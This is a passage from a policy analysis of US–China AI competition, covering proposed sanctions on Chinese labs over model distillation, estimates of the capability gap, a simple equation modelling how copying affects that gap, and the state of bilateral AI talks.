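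An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Just Security sets out the most detailed plan for penalties, in three stages:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence to send them American technology and would normally be refused.
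2. The president would declare an emergency over the copying. The government could then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and sanction the executives, engineers and resellers involved.
3. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the laboratories' American assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. It could also penalise foreign companies that kept supplying them.

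The first stage would do little to move customers, because a blacklisted firm can still publish its weights and sell its services, as Z.ai has continued to do since January 2025. Listed Chinese technology companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted business, according to research that Just Security cites.

The third stage would affect customers directly. Just Security expects disruption for businesses and governments that have built Chinese AI into their work. Sanctions would not delete the copies of models that customers already have, but an American cloud company would probably have to stop paying Moonshot for anything. The law on weights that are already public is less clear. The emergency powers statute exempts "informational materials", and American judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to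 ban TikTok.

CNAS thinks the government has enough evidence to act against copying without waiting to measure exactly how much it helps. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would also have officials identify the firms responsible. Fedasiuk, who would impose sanctions only for large-scale fraud, argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk also argues that ending the copying would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

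Companies can defend against copying without a new law. Zhou reports that Anthropic has introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to draw out a model's reasoning. Unlike a ban on Chinese models, the feature takes no product away from customers, but it may annoy those who edit their conversations for innocent reasons.

### Retaliation and protected incumbents

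China's commerce ministry threatened on 20 October to take "all necessary measures" against actions that did substantive harm to Chinese interests, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026).

American AI developers have little business in China for Beijing to take away, so Just Security expects any serious retaliation to come through critical minerals. The United States can process very little of its own heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. A sanction meant to protect Anthropic could therefore hurt an American carmaker. This threat already seems to have influenced the administration's decision to hold off on blacklisting DeepSeek.

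Another objection is that a ban would protect the biggest American AI firms from cheaper competitors. Fedasiuk warns that limiting American developers to models that nobody could distil would shield two or three leading laboratories and harm everyone else. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that treating open models as a danger that requires licensing goes against free-market principles, and Huang said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Huang's company sells chips to the people who run those models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have just as clear an interest in restricting them.

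The objection is strong against a general ban but weaker against penalties for fraud. A start-up in Denver that builds a product on DeepSeek's weights has deceived nobody, and a ban would force it to pay more or rebuild its product. Punishing Moonshot for using thousands of fake accounts wouldn't stop it from competing on price with models it had trained honestly. In practice, a penalty for fraud could have some of the same effects as a ban, since blocking sanctions on Moonshot would also hurt its innocent customers.

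Some of those customers could use Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra instead of a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is free on OpenRouter and was among the site's nine most-used models in November. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends more support for American open models, incentives for companies to license them permissively, and a recalibration of export controls. Unlike a ban on Chinese models, a good American open model would also give the bank in Jakarta something it could download and Washington could not switch off.

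## Would slowing American developers put Chinese firms ahead?

If American developers stopped work on new models, Chinese firms could probably catch up within about a year. If the Americans only slowed down, whether Chinese firms caught up would depend on how much they rely on copying, because a firm that learns from a competitor's models has less to learn when the competitor slows down.

### The argument against slowing down

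In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

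Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still accept this argument. Suppose the next generation of models could help an attacker shut down a country's power grid. Congress can stop Anthropic from building such a model but has no such power over Moonshot. If Moonshot is six months behind, an American ban would delay the danger for a while, and the first company to build the model would have no independent court to turn to when officials make demands. American utilities would also lose their best chance of finding their own weaknesses before attackers do. And because developers use their models to speed up AI research, a Chinese lead might be hard to reverse.

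Anthropic also wants American firms to stay ahead of laboratories under Communist Party control. But it says those laboratories have stayed close behind through distillation and loopholes in export controls, and the US government could address both without loosening any safety rules.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would nearly halt American AI development. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and any with certain "precursor" traits. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

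In November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

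Neither proposal could stop a Chinese firm from training a model in China, so the argument applies fully to both. It is much weaker against milder rules. For example, the outside audits that six American companies accepted in December need not delay a model.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Just Security puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China that the lag was "several months or more", and that American models clearly led in everything from mathematics to long tasks for AI agents.

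In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls, China's still-developing chips and the American crackdown on distillation.

Other estimates compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was around 3%, according to the state-owned newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These percentages are a poor guide to how many months Chinese firms are behind, because the last few points on a hard test can take longer to gain than the first fifty. A single strong release, such as GLM-5.2 in June, can also change the figure a lot.

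SCSP measures the American lead with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. The lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

Those five points represent roughly four months of progress. The best American score was about 142 in January 2025 and rose by 21 points in the 17 months before Fable's release, or about 1.2 points a month. K3 also came out more than a month after Fable, so the lag is at least five months. The scores are approximate and progress isn't steady, but the result fits the other estimates.

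One impressive model can also make a country look closer to the frontier than it usually is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, accounts for this by giving both a range for the current gap and a longer-term trend. The trend smooths out a one-off success such as K3, but it can hide a real change of pace.

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. American developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so their true lead is probably longer.

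### How much of the progress comes from copying?

An American official told Reuters that the American government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither account is neutral, because the American government is considering penalties for copying and people close to the firms naturally want credit for their engineers' work.

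Fedasiuk favours sanctions but mostly agrees with the people close to the firms. He accepts that distillation helped their models learn to reason, but he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. He also credits Moonshot with inventing its system for coordinating large groups of AI agents. SCSP also recognises real Chinese engineering gains.

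Small experiments show that copying can greatly improve a particular skill. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers generated by one of Google's Gemini models. Qwen's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made the model reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips.

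In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with independent training. It trained one copy of a Qwen model with reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first scored 47% on the same competition and the second 73%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works very well for smaller models, but that moving beyond the current limits may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

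Distillation transfers some things better than others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style and impressed human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

None of these experiments measured what copying adds to a model as strong as Kimi K3. They suggest that copying can quickly bring a student model closer to its teacher in chosen skills, but they give no reason to expect the student to overtake it. According to AsiaOne, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other firms' breakthroughs.

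### A simple model of the gap

A short equation shows why the cause of the gap matters:

*change in G each month = leader's pace − follower's own pace − k × G*

G is the gap, in months of progress at the leader's normal speed. Each side's pace is the months of progress it makes in one calendar month, so a leader working normally has a pace of 1.0. The copying rate, k, is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by training on the leader's models.

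Suppose the leader's pace is 1.0, the follower's own pace is 0.4, and k is 0.1 a month. These numbers are invented, but they produce a realistic gap. When the follower is six months behind, copying adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 to its pace, so both sides advance at 1.0 and the gap stays at six months. A larger or smaller gap would move back toward six months, because the follower has more to copy the further behind it is.

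Suppose a safety law cuts the leader's pace to 0.5. After a year, the gap shrinks to about two and a half months, and it eventually settles at one month. At that point copying adds only 0.1 to the follower's pace, just enough to keep up. The follower could pass the leader only if its pace without copying were above 0.5, and it is still 0.4.

Copying holds the follower back when the leader slows down, but helps it catch up if the leader stops completely. The follower can then go on copying the leader's existing models and draw level after about nine months, rather than the 15 it would need without copying.

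A steady six-month gap could also come from a follower that copies less and does more of its own research:

| Follower's own pace | Copying (k) | Leader slows to half speed | Leader stops | Lead left after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Follower never passes | Level after 9 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Level after 18 months | Level after 7 months | 0.8 months |
| 1.0 | 0 | Level after 12 months | Level after 6 months | None |

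The cause of the gap matters a lot if American firms slow to half speed, but much less if they stop. The case against a moderate slowdown is weaker if China's progress comes mainly from distillation than if it comes from the work of Chinese engineers. Members of the Trump administration blame distillation and also warn against slowing down, although the first position weakens the second.

A year after a pause ends, the leader in the first row would have rebuilt its advantage to about 4.6 months. In the last row, it would never recover its advantage, because both sides would advance at the same speed.

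Even the first row should worry people who value the American lead. Cutting that lead from six months to one would leave a bank five fewer months to find and fix its own weaknesses with an American model before criminals can download an equally capable Chinese one. But the slowdown would also delay the Chinese model and give researchers longer to work on safety.

The model treats each country as a single developer and progress as a single number. It leaves out chips and assumes that American firms never get better at blocking copiers. It also leaves out what followers learn from published research and from staff who change jobs, which would have much the same effect as extra copying. If AI increasingly does AI research, whoever is ahead may speed up, and a lost lead would be harder to recover than the equation implies. The model also assumes that the follower can copy the leader's best work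 as soon as it exists, which isn't true of unreleased AI systems.

### What could change the result

A developer can keep its best models private while it improves them, so that copiers learn only from older ones. Anthropic reports that only one of the misuse cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case involved distillation.

If the leader's public models trailed its private ones by three months in the first row of the table, the true gap would settle at nine months, while the gap between public models would return to six. A law that required three months of testing before release could therefore lengthen the American lead, as long as development continued during the tests. Customers would have to wait longer for new models, and the developer would have to wait longer for its revenue, which could slow its work. But a rule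 about releasing models clearly affects the race differently from a rule about building them.

Chip controls slow the follower's own research. If the controls lowered its pace from 0.4 to 0.3, the gap would settle at seven months, and a leader that stopped would keep its lead for 12 months instead of nine. The controls would probably also reduce copying. CNAS describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing, and Chan says that Chinese start-ups suffer most from the shortage.

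The controls got stricter in November, when a new American rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Washington is also restricting the advanced chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few of the H200 chips they could still buy with a licence, and that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, but if he is right about the chips, American developers have more room to slow down than his other remarks imply.

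Blocking copiers has a similar effect. If American firms cut copying by a third, the gap in the first row would slowly grow to nine months, the figure in Ahmed's warning.

A mutual agreement would answer the race argument most directly, because American firms wouldn't be slowing down alone. It would have to cover copying, because if both countries stopped their own research but Chinese firms kept training on American models' answers, the six-month gap would halve in about seven months. It would also need a way to detect violations. In the first row, a Chinese firm that secretly carried on would catch up after nine months, so American officials would have to find out and respond before then. A longer lead would give them more time, which is a reason to negotiate before the gap closes.

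### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI risks, but the talks involve no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). They held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip controls were not on the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

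Trump and Xi approved the alert channel at the White House a few days later and agreed to hold another round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after the administration's name for AI.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Those exchanges could make both countries' models safer without affecting the race much. A week after his speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

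In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits military use of AI but does not limit how quickly companies develop it.

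It isn't clear whether the separate round of talks promised for November took place. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would draw up an action plan for stable relations, but gave no details or timetable. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January. A former Chinese foreign ministry official told Reuters he didn't expect "very big progress".
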